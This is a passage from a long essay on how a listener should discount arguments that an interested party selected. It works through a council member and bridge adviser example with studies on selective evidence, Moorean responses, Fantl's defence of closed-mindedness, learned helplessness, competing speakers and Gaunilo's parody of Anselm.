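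Barnett and colleagues used their game with five hidden sticks to look more closely at who makes this inference. The 723 participants knew that one contestant wanted the judge to think the sticks averaged more than 5 inches and the other wanted the opposite. Before judging, each participant saw an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and predicted which one each contestant would show first. About two-thirds expected the contestants to show their strongest evidence.

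The participants then acted as the judge and saw a single stick. When it only weakly supported the contestant who showed it, such as a 6-inch stick from the one arguing for "longer", the participants who expected the strongest evidence moved against that contestant. They gave an average rating of 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 meant complete agreement with the contestant. The other third averaged 50.1.

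The first group was right to shift its beliefs away from the contestant's side, but it should have shifted them much further. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant always shows the longest stick, a 6-inch stick leaves only about a 4% chance that the average is above 5 inches. But the participants may not have been certain that the contestant would do this. Barnett and colleagues also measured participants' expectations instead of assigning them, so another difference between the groups, such as attention or motivation, could explain part of the result.

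### Suspecting the source and believing the claim

A listener may notice that a speaker is selective and still become more confident in what the speaker says. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) asked 571 people to read about a journalist's article on a political candidate or climate change. The article reported the views of two or three people. In one version, all of them were at least 90% confident that they would vote for the candidate, or that humans cause climate change. In the other, one of them was 4% confident. The readers did not know the journalist's aim or how many other people they had interviewed.

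Readers of the unanimous version most often judged the author biased, while readers of the version with a dissenter most often judged the author impartial. Yet after reading, those who saw the unanimous version were on average 82.8% confident in the claim, compared with 69.0% for those who saw the other version. Suspicion of the author may have reduced the unanimous article's effect, but it did not eliminate it.

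This was not necessarily an error. In a companion study, 566 people played the journalist and chose up to three views from a set of five, ten or fifteen that contained one dissenter. Most included the dissenter, and did so as often with fifteen views as with five. Average confidence in the larger sets was above 80%, so readers of the unanimous article could end up closer to the full set of views than readers of the apparently balanced one. Perfors and colleagues suggest that communicators may include a dissenter to look impartial. In Dziuda's model, a persuader reveals some unfavourable arguments for the same reason.

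### Changing what a listener finds acceptable

The bridge adviser may also be able to change which premises the council member approves. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The order changed judgements of the scenarios by similar amounts in all three groups. It also substantially changed how willing the philosophers were to endorse the related general principles afterwards.

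An arguer could use this effect, although nobody in the experiment was arguing for a conclusion. An arguer who needs a moral principle as a premise can first present the cases that make it look most plausible. The listener may then accept a premise she would have rejected after seeing the same cases in another order, even if she is trained in philosophy. Her pass rate for an argument therefore depends partly on what the arguer shows her before she checks it.

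### What the experiments leave out

People partly discount selected arguments. They become more sceptical when they know that the speaker chose from a larger pool, and many correctly treat a weak case as evidence against its conclusion. But they correct too little, even when they have practice and know the pool, and they often forget about evidence they can't see unless something reminds them of it.

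None of these experiments gave listeners a long valid argument and asked them to approve its premises, and few studies of any kind test such arguments directly. The legal cases come closest, because their arguments reinterpreted facts that the students already had. The hardest part of the council member's task is estimating how often she would approve a false premise, which the adviser may know better than she does. The experiments with balls and numbers leave this part out, because the receivers knew how often each letter appeared in each urn and couldn't mistake a D for an A.

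A direct test would give people ten-premise arguments for conclusions that the experimenters know to be true or false. Some participants would see the only draft written for a conclusion, while others would see the best of a hundred drafts, and the experimenters would tell some people in each group which kind they were seeing. Comparing participants' confidence with how often the conclusions were true would show how close they come to discounting selected arguments as much as they should.

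## Keeping a belief against an argument with no visible flaw

Suppose that before she met the adviser, the council member was 90% confident that the bridge would not pay for itself. She had read the accounts of similar bridges, and most of those bridges had lost money. Now she has a valid argument that it will pay for itself, she accepts each of its ten premises, and she has found no flaw after a week of searching. She could change her mind, or she could conclude that some premise is false even though she can't say which.

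Rejecting a premise in this way is called a Moorean response, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (McPherson 2009) describes the best-known example. Some philosophers had argued that the external world does not exist, or that nobody can know it does. Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and took this as proof that the external world exists. If his reply works, it shows that the opposing argument contains a mistake, but not where the mistake is.

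The ten premises and the claim that the bridge won't pay cannot all be true, so the council member must reject at least one of them. Logic alone doesn't determine which, so it can't settle whether she should follow Moore. The online essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* illustrates this choice with an example from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients had a fraction as a solution, x² = 2 would have one, and some whole number would be both even and odd. Mathematicians therefore reject the assumption. If every polynomial equation has a solution, then x² = −1 has one, and some number is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians accept this strange conclusion and call such numbers imaginary.

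### Weighing one belief against ten premises

Moore compared how certain he was of an argument's assumptions with how certain he was of the belief it challenged. He thought one of Bertrand Russell's sceptical arguments rested on four assumptions. He replied that he was more certain of knowing that the thing in front of him was a pencil than of any one of the four, let alone all of them.

A Moorean response requires only that the belief be more credible than the premises taken together, so he didn't need to be that certain. In the bridge example, the council member gives her belief 90% and each of the ten premises 95%. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%, so her belief is more credible than the premises together. If she instead dropped the least credible of the eleven claims, she would drop her belief, because the adviser has spread the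 doubt over ten premises and each one looks stronger than the belief.

She also doesn't have to accept or reject the conclusion outright. Suppose she formed her views about the bridge and the premises on separate grounds, and treated them as independent until she saw the argument. Those views implied a probability of about 54% that all ten premises are true and the bridge still doesn't pay. The argument shows that this combination is impossible. If she removes it and scales the remaining probabilities to total 100%, her credence that the bridge will pay rises from 10% to 22%. Her credence in each premise falls from 95% to 89%, so none of them stands out as the false one.

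If all ten doubts were about the same possible recession, there would be a 95% chance that all the premises were true, and the same calculation would raise her credence that the bridge will pay to 69%. A Moorean response is therefore much weaker when the premises are likely to be all true or all false.

These figures assume that her 90% reflects good evidence. McPherson points out that people can be confident through wishful thinking, so confidence is only a rough guide to how well supported a belief is. He lists four other things to compare:

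- whether many people outside philosophy already accept the surprising conclusion
- how many other beliefs we would have to change if we accepted it
- how well each side fits our ordinary and scientific ways of finding things out
- whether there is a credible explanation of why people would hold the belief even without good evidence for it

Moore's belief that he has hands does very well by these standards, but an argument can follow Moore's pattern and still be bad. McPherson illustrates this with someone who, on first hearing that bricks are mostly empty space, replies that this brick is obviously solid and so the physics must be wrong.

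In a passage that Fantl quotes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Thomas Kelly suggests that a listener who cannot find a flaw in an argument should ask what best explains this. There may be no flaw, or she may not be good enough at finding one. If her own limits are the better explanation, she should keep her belief. Kelly notes that this kind of dogmatism is modest because it rests on her doubts about her own ability.

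### What the adviser's search adds

The adviser chose the premises because the council member would approve them, so her approval is weaker evidence than usual that they are true. She read the accounts of other bridges before the adviser began searching, and nobody had chosen them to make her doubt this bridge. The 22% figure used her credences in the premises without adjusting for the adviser's selection. If the adviser had a hundred drafts to choose from, the earlier likelihood-ratio model gives 11%, barely above the 10% she started with.

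The adviser's motives can fairly count against the argument. One objection is that a tobacco company's motives are a reason to doubt its bare assertion that smoking is safe, but not to doubt an argument, which anyone can examine on its merits. Fantl considers this objection and is inclined to discount arguments from biased sources in some cases, but says he has no decisive argument for doing so. The adviser's search provides one, because it makes the listener more likely to have misjudged the argument's merits.

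Her earlier belief deserves this advantage only if nobody selected the evidence for it. If the ferry company sent her the accounts and left out every profitable bridge, she should discount those accounts as well. Her belief and her doubts about the premises may also have the same source, as when she doubts the bridge only because she doubts that traffic will grow. If the adviser brings a good traffic survey, she can't use her belief about the bridge as a separate reason to reject the traffic premise.

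The advantage also disappears if the argument comes from an engineer who began with no view and would have reported either answer. Forming a belief first is not an advantage in itself, so she should end up with the same credence whether she hears the ferry company or the adviser first.

### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

Fantl asks whether people can still know something after refusing to be swayed by an argument against it. He counts a person as open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become less confident in their own view after spending significant time with the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. They must also be willing to follow fair procedures and not be disposed to let their feelings decide the matter. If the council member would listen to the adviser for a month, find nothing wrong and remain exactly as confident as before,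 she is closed-minded in this sense.

Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" if someone has examined it at reasonable length, finds every step compelling and has at most a vague idea of what might be wrong. His case that knowledge can survive such an argument has three premises:

1. If you know something controversial in a field where you have no special training, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it.
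2. If there could easily be such an argument, then finding one will sometimes make no difference to whether you know.
3. People do know some controversial things of this kind, with support well above the minimum that knowledge requires.

It follows that people sometimes keep their knowledge after finding an apparently flawless argument against it.

Fantl defends the first premise by noting that on any controversial question, clever people try to build convincing arguments for each side. Many of these arguments use methods a layperson can't judge. He calls this the Principle of Modesty.

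For the second, he points to Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Most people can't say what is wrong with them, but they still know that things move. He also recalls a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Sam sees his home being destroyed and wants to turn back. Galadriel reminds him that he already knew such things might be happening when he decided to go on. Similarly, if your evidence was strong enough to give you knowledge when you knew a convincing counterargument might exist, it may still be strong enough when you meet one.

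Readers are most likely to dispute the third premise. Fantl replies that controversy doesn't prevent someone from having very strong evidence. People argue about the age of the Earth and about how many people died in the Holocaust, but the evidence on both is overwhelming. He adds that even philosophers who think disagreement should usually lower our confidence look for ways to avoid suspending judgement on every controversial question.

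Fantl's conclusion requires that a person can know an argument is misleading without knowing where it goes wrong. In his example, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon and has no idea how they got there, but still knows who committed the murder. Similarly, someone shown a trick proof that 1 = 0 knows that it contains an error before noticing that one step divides by zero. To expose the flaw, they would also have to explain why the argument fails to support its conclusion.

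### Why an amateur should expect to be stumped

So far Fantl has argued only that knowledge can sometimes survive. To say when, he uses the probability rule that surprising evidence has more force than unsurprising evidence. Let M mean that an argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless to a particular person. By Bayes' theorem:

P(M given AF) = P(AF given M) × P(M) / P(AF)

Suppose someone can't find a flaw in an argument against something they believe. If misleading arguments seem flawless to them at least as often as arguments of its kind do in general, failing to find a flaw gives them no reason to be less confident that the argument is misleading. If misleading arguments seem flawless slightly less often, they should become slightly less confident, but they can still have knowledge if they started with more support than knowledge requires.

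Suppose that, before examining an argument, an amateur and an expert are both 99% confident that it is misleading. Each would find no flaw in 60% of similar arguments that aren't misleading. The amateur would also find no flaw in 50% of misleading ones, while the expert would find no flaw in only 2%. If neither finds a flaw in this argument, the amateur should still be 98.8% confident that it is misleading, but the expert should be only 77% confident.

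Under Fantl's version of this result, which he calls the Novice Knowledge Principle, a person's knowledge can often survive an apparently flawless argument that uses kinds of evidence or methods they aren't trained to judge.

Fantl tests the principle on a case similar to the bridge adviser's. A surgeon tells an injured worker that a bone in her wrist is broken, and her employer sends her to the company doctor for a second opinion. While waiting, she sees her X-ray on the desk with a note saying that no fracture is visible, and she can't see one either. Such an X-ray would be surprising if the bone were broken, so he accepts that she may no longer know it is broken, even though she can't read X-rays. But if she was certain beforehand that the company doctor would produce something designed to fool a layperson, finding the X-ray should leave her confidence unchanged. The council member is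 in much the same position with an adviser who has hundreds of drafts to choose from.

Distrusting her judgement of the adviser's argument need not make the council member distrust her own reasons. Fantl makes this kind of point with an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns they have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. They should become much less confident in their answer, even if the drug had no effect on them and their reasoning was correct. But they would have no reason to doubt their memory of breakfast, because the drug affects only logic puzzles. The council member may likewise be a poor judge of traffic models but a good judge of published accounts.

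Fantl's test is whether evidence of a given kind could give the person knowledge by itself. Someone who can't assess climate data can still learn about global warming from scientists' agreement, and can keep that knowledge when a lone critic presents a technical argument they can't answer. The test doesn't protect a belief that rests only on the absence of evidence against it. Someone who has never seen a mammal with 37 legs may know that there are none, but they lose that knowledge if they see one, because they can judge the sighting as well as they could judge the earlier absence of sightings.

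People tend to find faults in arguments they dislike, including sound ones, so the council member shouldn't become much more confident in her belief just because something in the adviser's argument looks wrong to her.

An honest arguer can overcome an amateur's distrust by teaching them how to check the argument. Fantl thinks this is one reason academic authors should present the opposing case well. A reader who learns from that case how to judge such arguments, and still finds no flaw, has less excuse for staying unconvinced. The bridge adviser could bring in an independent engineer to explain how traffic models usually fail. The council member's later approval would then be better evidence, unless the adviser had also selected the engineer.

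### Expert opinion and the limits of amateurism

One reviewer of Fantl's book argues that expert opinion is what protects the amateur. Suppose a logician gives an ingenious argument that some contradictions are true. The reviewer says that a reader who can't answer the argument can still reject it, but only because they have good reason to think that most logicians reject it too. A reader who had no idea what logicians thought, and merely found it obvious that contradictions can't be true, would no longer know that they can't.

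Fantl doesn't deny that expert testimony is often a person's best evidence, but he says a strong sense that something is obvious can sometimes be enough for knowledge. For instance, people don't need training in ethics to know that some acts are horribly wrong. The reviewer's objection is more persuasive for technical questions, where evidence has done little to shape an amateur's sense of what is obvious. The council member's feeling that the bridge will lose money would be weak evidence if she had never read any bridge's accounts.

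The reviewer also thinks that being an amateur undermines the person's original reasons. Fantl's distinction between evidence people can judge and evidence they can't doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone may understand a small part of the evidence well and have no idea whether the rest points the same way. If the council member knows of a large body of research on bridge finance that she can't follow, the few accounts she can read may be unrepresentative. Agreement among experts avoids this problem because the experts have seen the rest of the evidence, which is why Fantl's climate example works so well.

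In a related objection, an expert and an amateur both know something, and then neither can find a flaw in the same argument against it. The expert loses the knowledge, because an expert would probably have found the flaw in a misleading argument. According to the objection, it would be absurd for the amateur to see this happen and still have the knowledge. Fantl can accept this, because the expert's failure to find a flaw is new evidence for the amateur. In the example with the 99% starting credence, an amateur who learns of that failure should lower their credence to roughly the expert's 77%.

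In a 2024 symposium on the book, another philosopher imagined an amateur who thinks, "If I had studied this properly, I might have had to change my mind, so why should my laziness save my belief?" Fantl replied that the amateur could equally reason that an expert would probably find the flaw. The amateur knows only that they failed to find a flaw themselves, which is weak evidence, and can't treat this as though an expert had failed. But that is a good reason to consult an expert if one is easy to ask. The council member can send the argument to an engineer before deciding how much her own failure to find a flaw matters.

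### Learned helplessness

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* recommends a stronger policy, which also covers beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* when he was young and finding its account of ancient history obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they all seemed to have practically proved theories that contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

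Alexander could test his own judgement by reading rival cranks, even without knowing which theory was right. If five theories exclude one another and he finds the case for each convincing, at least four of the arguments that convinced him have false conclusions. His finding an argument convincing is therefore unreliable evidence in that field, although to measure how unreliable, he would also need to know how often arguments for true conclusions convince him.

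His policy applies only when he knows that a false argument would seem just as convincing to him as a true one, so that his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. Having sometimes been fooled by false arguments isn't enough, because if they convinced him half as often as true ones, a convincing argument would still double the odds of its conclusion.

Alexander says he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the person arguing with him is right, but the condition doesn't justify this even when it holds. If he gave the conclusion a credence of 5% before hearing the argument, he should still give it 5% afterwards. The condition also applies only to how convincing an argument seems. If an argument is based on a newly discovered inscription that archaeologists can examine, the inscription may be evidence even for someone who can't judge the argument.

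Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks most people should apply it much more widely, because otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could talk them into anything. He writes that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for "99% of people, 99% of the time", but gives no data for these figures. He also admires doctors who ignore exciting new studies until further trials and reviews support them.

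He acknowledges that something would be lost if everyone did this. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, so a society that never listened to them would keep its mistakes. The agreement of the archaeologists he trusts would also be worth little if they weren't willing to change their minds when they saw good arguments.

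### The dogmatism paradox

If knowledge can survive a convincing counterargument, it may seem that anyone who knows something can ignore all future evidence against it. This is the dogmatism paradox, which Gilbert Harman presented and attributed to Saul Kripke. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't steal it must be misleading, because it points to something false. Since you know this in advance, it seems you can disregard all such evidence.

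Harman answers that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that would have justified ignoring it. You may know today that Tom stole the book, but if a reliable witness says tomorrow that Tom was abroad on the day of the theft, you may no longer know it. In that case, you also no longer know that the witness's evidence is misleading.

Fantl accepts that some evidence destroys knowledge in this way, but he thinks this is less likely when someone should have expected the evidence. If Tom is guilty, we wouldn't expect a witness to place him abroad. We should, however, expect clever arguments against a controversial belief even if it is true. The council member should therefore react more strongly to an unexpected audit that contradicts the bridge accounts she read than to another polished argument from the adviser.

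However, Fantl thinks people should disregard an argument they know to be misleading. If they study it, he says, they will either find its flaw and confirm what they already knew, or fail to find it and perhaps be misled. The reviewer objects that, on this view, people should gain knowledge and then hide from evidence against it. Suppose you know that George Washington was the first US president, and a television programme is about to show many historians who say he wasn't. Fantl accepts that their testimony would destroy your knowledge. The reviewer argues that Fantl's view therefore implies you should change the channel before they speak.

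In this case changing the channel wouldn't help, because the announcement already tells you what the historians think. The objection is harder to answer when you don't know what you are about to hear. Suppose you are 99.9% confident in your belief about Washington, and that a large group of historians would deny it once in 100,000 times if you were right and half the time if you were wrong. If you heard them deny it, you should become about 98% confident that you had been wrong. Avoiding the programme would protect you from a very rare false alarm, but it would also make you miss true alarms, which are much more common. Listening is more dangerous when the speaker knows your blind spots and you don't know how to allow for them, but if you can discount what you hear, you have little reason to avoid it.

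Someone can also listen without being open-minded in Fantl's sense. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees with him that people rarely have to be open-minded towards claims they know are false. But she thinks they can still do good by talking to those who believe them. If a friend lost a job, spent months alone online and started to believe the QAnon conspiracy theory, she would try to understand what attracted the friend to it. Fantl worries that such conversations often work only if the listener seems more open to persuasion than she is. McCormick replies that keeping some intentions private need not be deceptive. The council member could instead tell the adviser that she expects to stay unconvinced but wants to find out which premise is wrong.

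### Calling every opponent a clever arguer

A fanatic can use the Moorean response as easily as a careful listener can. *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that it can become "a license for fanaticism", and cites Thomas Nagel's account of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian who believes in the resurrection to someone who remembers not committing a crime despite convincing evidence that they did. Nagel notes that, on Plantinga's view, people whose faith includes taking the Bible's chronology literally could regard all the scientific evidence against it as systematically misleading.

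Yudkowsky's warning about his own parable of the hired arguer applies here too, since a listener can call anyone who disagrees with her a clever arguer. She learns nothing from the label about how many arguments the person tried, or how often she herself approves arguments for false conclusions. If the council member dismissed a published audit because the adviser mentioned it, she would be discounting evidence that the adviser's search could hardly have affected.

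Fantl answers the worry about misuse by arguing that a principle can be true even if people misapply it. It is safe to give a peanut-free dish to someone with a peanut allergy, and that remains true even though a cook may be wrong about what is in the dish. Similarly, people who know that an argument is misleading should disregard it, even though others may wrongly think they know. This defends the principle, but it doesn't help a listener who can't tell whether she knows the argument is misleading or only thinks she does. She has to look at how she formed the belief the argument challenges, and whether she would have formed it even if it were false.

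### Moral conclusions

The Moorean response can protect false moral beliefs from clever arguments just as well as true ones. A slaveholder in 1800 could have used it against any abolitionist. He might have found every premise about suffering and human equality plausible, failed to find a flaw in the argument, and still concluded that one premise must be false because slavery seemed obviously permissible to him. He could also have said that the abolitionist had chosen the conclusion first and then looked for premises a slaveholder would accept.

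Fantl's principle doesn't protect the slaveholder, because nobody can know something false. But the slaveholder would have thought he knew, so the principle would not have helped him discover his mistake.

In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, McPherson considers how meat-eaters might answer Tom Regan's and James Rachels's arguments for vegetarianism by saying that eating meat is plainly permissible, so one of the premises must be false. McPherson finds this strikingly similar to Moore's original reply, but argues that we shouldn't assume all Moorean arguments are equally good.

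In his 2009 paper, McPherson explains why Moorean arguments tend to be weaker when they defend moral beliefs than when they defend belief in the external world. His main example is directed at moral error theory, the view that moral language ascribes properties such as wrongness to actions, but nothing has them. The argument is that torturing innocent children for fun is wrong, so error theory is false. Nearly everyone is confident that such torture is wrong. But many people outside philosophy are drawn to moral scepticism, while hardly any doubt that the external world exists. Giving up moral beliefs would also leave physics and everyday perception intact, whereas giving up the external world would undermine both.

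McPherson thinks the most serious difference is that moral beliefs are more open to debunking explanations, which explain why people hold a belief without supposing that they have good evidence for it. Emotions such as disgust can affect moral judgement. People also adjust their values to suit their interests, like a union leader who changes his views after a promotion to management. Harman suggested that morality forbids harming people more strictly than it requires helping them because of a tacit compromise between rich and poor. Everyone gains from a ban on harm, but the rich would lose more than they gained from a strong duty to help. McPherson claims that enough of these explanations are credible to weaken a moral belief's standing, though he doesn't claim that they are correct.

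Defenders of the Moorean response reply that the debunking arguments are themselves doubtful. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, argues that some moral claims are better supported than the combined premises of any sceptical argument against them. *Metaethical Mooreanism* makes the same point about evolutionary debunking arguments, which it says depend on a "bloated conjunction" of controversial commitments. Doubts about a debunker's premises add up, just as they do for the adviser's ten premises. This reply is a strong defence of the belief that torturing children for fun is wrong, but a much weaker defence of the slaveholder's belief, because the claim that self-interest affects people's views about their own property needs few controversial assumptions.

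Kelly's version of the Moorean response also recommends keeping judgements about particular cases when they conflict with general principles. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against this preference. In moral disputes, it could let a slaveholder's judgement that his own household was acceptable take priority over a general principle of equality.

Alexander's condition applies to a person's own convictions. If the slaveholder would have felt certain that slavery was permissible whether or not it was, his certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence against the abolitionist's argument. He would need another reason to reject a premise. This test is much less damaging to the belief that torturing children is wrong, because people hold that belief even when they gain nothing from it.

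Comparisons with past errors are harder to use. Fantl discusses Josephine Ross's observation that opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to the welfare of children, as opponents of interracial marriage had. He would like to be able to dismiss new arguments that resemble discredited ones, and calls this the "here-we-go-again" induction. But opponents of abortion use the same strategy when they compare denying that a fetus is fully human with denying that slaves were. Fantl hopes some restricted version will work, but doesn't rely on it.

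Resisting a convincing argument can also prevent a moral error. A law student commenting under *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* reports researching the history of American eugenics and finding its supporters' legal and scientific arguments very convincing. In *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student can't tell whether Butler's Catholicism, his temperament or luck led him to the right answer. A dissent without reasons doesn't show how reliable the judge's convictions were, but following the argument led the other eight judges to approve a serious wrong.

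Suppose the adviser next argues that the council may demolish forty riverside homes without compensating the owners. The council member is sure that this would be unjust, but she can't find a flaw in the argument. Acting on her conviction would cost the council money, so self-interest doesn't explain it, and she has good reason to keep it. If the adviser instead argued that the council must pay the owners in full, and she felt just as sure that it didn't have to, she should trust that conviction much less, because self-interest could explain it.

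## Tests a listener can apply to a selected argument

So far the council member has judged the adviser's argument by guessing N and f, and her answer depends heavily on those guesses. She can improve them by asking for things that would be harder to produce if the conclusion were false.

### The opposite case

She could ask someone else for the best argument that the bridge will *not* pay for itself within twenty years, and check it as carefully as she checked the adviser's. This measures whether a similar search could have led her to the opposite conclusion. Suppose each side searches ten candidates with the earlier pass rates, 0.2 for a true conclusion and 0.02 for a false one, and that one side's success doesn't affect the other's. If she starts with a credence of 10% that the bridge will pay, there are four possible results:

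| Which argument passes | Chance if the bridge will pay | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser's | 73% | 2% | 37 | 80% |
| Both | 16% | 16% | 1 | 10% |
| Neither | 9% | 9% | 1 | 10% |
| Only the opposite case | 2% | 73% | 1/37 | 0.3% |

The adviser's success alone has a likelihood ratio of 4.9 and raises her credence to 35%. The other side's failure is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 37.

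With a hundred candidates on each side, both arguments pass about 87% of the time, and her credence usually stays at 10%. In nearly all the remaining cases, only the argument for the true conclusion passes. Under the model, she would then be almost certain of that conclusion, but a single blind spot, such as a misunderstanding about tolls, could have made her reject every argument against the bridge.

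The two searches also have to be equally thorough. If the adviser tried a hundred candidates and the opponent only ten, and both found an argument that passes, her credence should fall to about 3%, because the opponent succeeded with far fewer tries. A failed search is weak evidence if it wasn't thorough. If she spends an evening writing one argument against the bridge and then finds a flaw in it, that failure has a ratio of only 1.2. Combined with the adviser's success with ten candidates, it should bring her credence to 40%, half the figure in the table.

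A capable adviser can therefore beat the test by offering to supply the opposite case, perhaps as a chapter of "objections considered" in which every objection is weak. The adviser might also have the opponent defend the wrong claim. "No bridge here could ever make money" is much easier to refute than "this bridge will not repay its loan within twenty years", and refuting it doesn't support the adviser's conclusion. The council member should write the opposing claim herself, as the exact negation of the adviser's conclusion.

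Thinking about the missing side can help even when there is no opponent to present it. In a study by Brenner and colleagues, students judged one-sided legal cases better after being asked about the other side's arguments. Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, is a more developed form of the opposite-case test.

### A second speaker who wants to be believed

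If the ferry company argues against the bridge, it can present its own case and also show the council member what is wrong with the adviser's. In a 1986 paper on relying on interested parties, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when this is enough to protect an unsophisticated listener. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) describes their model as one in which speakers can be vague but can't lie. Each speaker names a set of possibilities that must include the true one.

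Suppose the bridge needs €5 million a year in tolls to repay its loan, and both speakers know that it will collect €4 million. The adviser truthfully says that income will be between €3 million and €9 million. A trusting council member assumes the middle of the range, €6 million, and is ready to approve the bridge until the ferry company proves that the figure is €4 million. She then rejects it. If the true figure were €6 million, the ferry company would give the vague range and the adviser would prove the exact number. She decides correctly in both cases, without ever asking why someone gave her a range. In the earlier unravelling argument, she had to be suspicious of silence. Here she doesn't, because the speakers are rivals and the one whose case the true figure supports will reveal it.

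Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known. If the ferry company has secretly agreed to run the toll booths, there may be no speaker who wants to reveal that the bridge would lose money. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, prove a version for two speakers with opposite biases and a listener choosing between two actions. The speaker who agrees with the listener about the right action can always prove the facts and get that action chosen, so the listener never chooses the wrong action in equilibrium. If she heard only the adviser, she could still choose wrongly when the bridge would lose money and the adviser wanted it anyway.

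The speakers must be able to prove at least some of what they know. According to *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995), surprisingly little proof is needed if the listener knows that the speakers' preferences conflict.

If nobody can prove anything, most of the protection disappears. Sanesi and Vaccari consider an outcome in which each speaker recommends the action they prefer. The adviser recommends the bridge unless it would be a disaster, and the ferry company opposes it unless it would be a triumph. The council member knows what to do if they agree, but they usually disagree, and then she learns only that the bridge is somewhere between a disaster and a triumph. A more extreme opponent never helps her in this outcome, because it disagrees with the adviser in more cases.

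Many real claims fall between these extremes, since a speaker can exaggerate but risks a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) found that two opposed speakers convey only part of what they know when the penalties are too small to rule out misreporting. In the later paper, where larger lies bring larger penalties, Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding an opponent helps the listener if that opponent faces a large enough penalty for misreporting. But they also find that a listener who is sceptical enough can learn almost everything from one speaker, and may then do better without the second. The council member should therefore prefer an opponent who would be penalised for lying, such as an engineer who could be struck off for a false statement.

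Adding a speaker can also reduce what the first one discloses. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study speakers who may or may not have evidence and must pay to disclose it. An adviser with a mildly favourable survey might pay for an audit of it, because silence would make the council member too pessimistic. If the adviser expects the ferry company's evidence to correct some of that pessimism anyway, the adviser has less reason to buy the audit. The ferry company reasons in the same way, so the council member can end up worse off with both speakers than with one. If speakers must instead pay to hide evidence, the effect reverses, and each speaker discloses more when the other does.

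The experiments are less encouraging than the theorem. Minozzi and Woon (2019) had advisers send messages that the listener couldn't check, and varied the number of advisers and their biases. Listeners did no better with two advisers than with one, even when the advisers had opposing interests. In every version, they learned more than theory predicts, apparently because the advisers exaggerated in a simple way and the listeners allowed for it. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that hearing competing experts did not by itself lead unsophisticated participants to decide as sophisticated ones did. Competition seems to help more when liars face a penalty or someone may check their claims.

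In the model of the adviser's search, a good critic lowers f. If the ferry company can expose the error in four out of five arguments that would otherwise have fooled the council member, f falls from 0.02 to 0.004. With a hundred candidates, the ratio for an argument that survives rises from 1.15 to 3, and her credence rises to 25% instead of 11%. But an adviser who expects a critic will look for premises that are hard to prove false. The ferry company may know that a traffic model is wrong but be unable to convince a council member who can't read it.

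### The same argument for an absurd conclusion

A listener who can't find the flaw in an argument can try the same reasoning on a conclusion she knows to be false. A famous example concerns the eleventh-century theologian Anselm, who defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive. Even someone who denies that God exists has this idea, he argued, so God exists at least in the mind. But existing in reality is greater than existing only in the mind, so if God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

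The monk Gaunilo replied to Anselm by describing a lost island more excellent than any other land. We can think of the island, so it exists in the mind. If it existed only there, an island that also existed in reality would be more excellent. The lost island must then be real, by Anselm's reasoning. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* points out that someone who accepts the comparison knows that Anselm's argument goes wrong somewhere but still can't explain where.

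Suppose the argument for God and the parody about the island have the same form, and our reasons for accepting the premises about God are no better than our reasons for accepting the matching premises about the island. If the argument proved that God exists, the parody would also prove that the island exists, which is false. So either the form is invalid or the reasons are too weak. The parody doesn't show which, and God may still exist even if this argument fails.

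Defenders of Anselm have tried to show that the case of God differs from that of the island. Modern versions of the argument rely on the premise that God's existence is possible, with God defined so that possible existence implies actual existence. *In Behalf of 'In Behalf of the Fool'* (Grim, 1982) discusses two replies that accept this premise for God but deny it for the island. Charles Hartshorne objected that islands result from causes that might have failed, so no island could exist necessarily. Alvin Plantinga objected that there can be no greatest possible island, because another could always have more palm trees.

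Grim answers Hartshorne by defining an island that exists in the actual world if it is possible, but need not exist necessarily. Against Plantinga, he notes that too many palm trees would spoil an island, and that the parody doesn't need the greatest island. It works with an island that has exactly 40,000 palm trees, each producing 1,000 coconuts a year. He also defines three distinct all-powerful gods and derives polytheism from the premise that each is possible.

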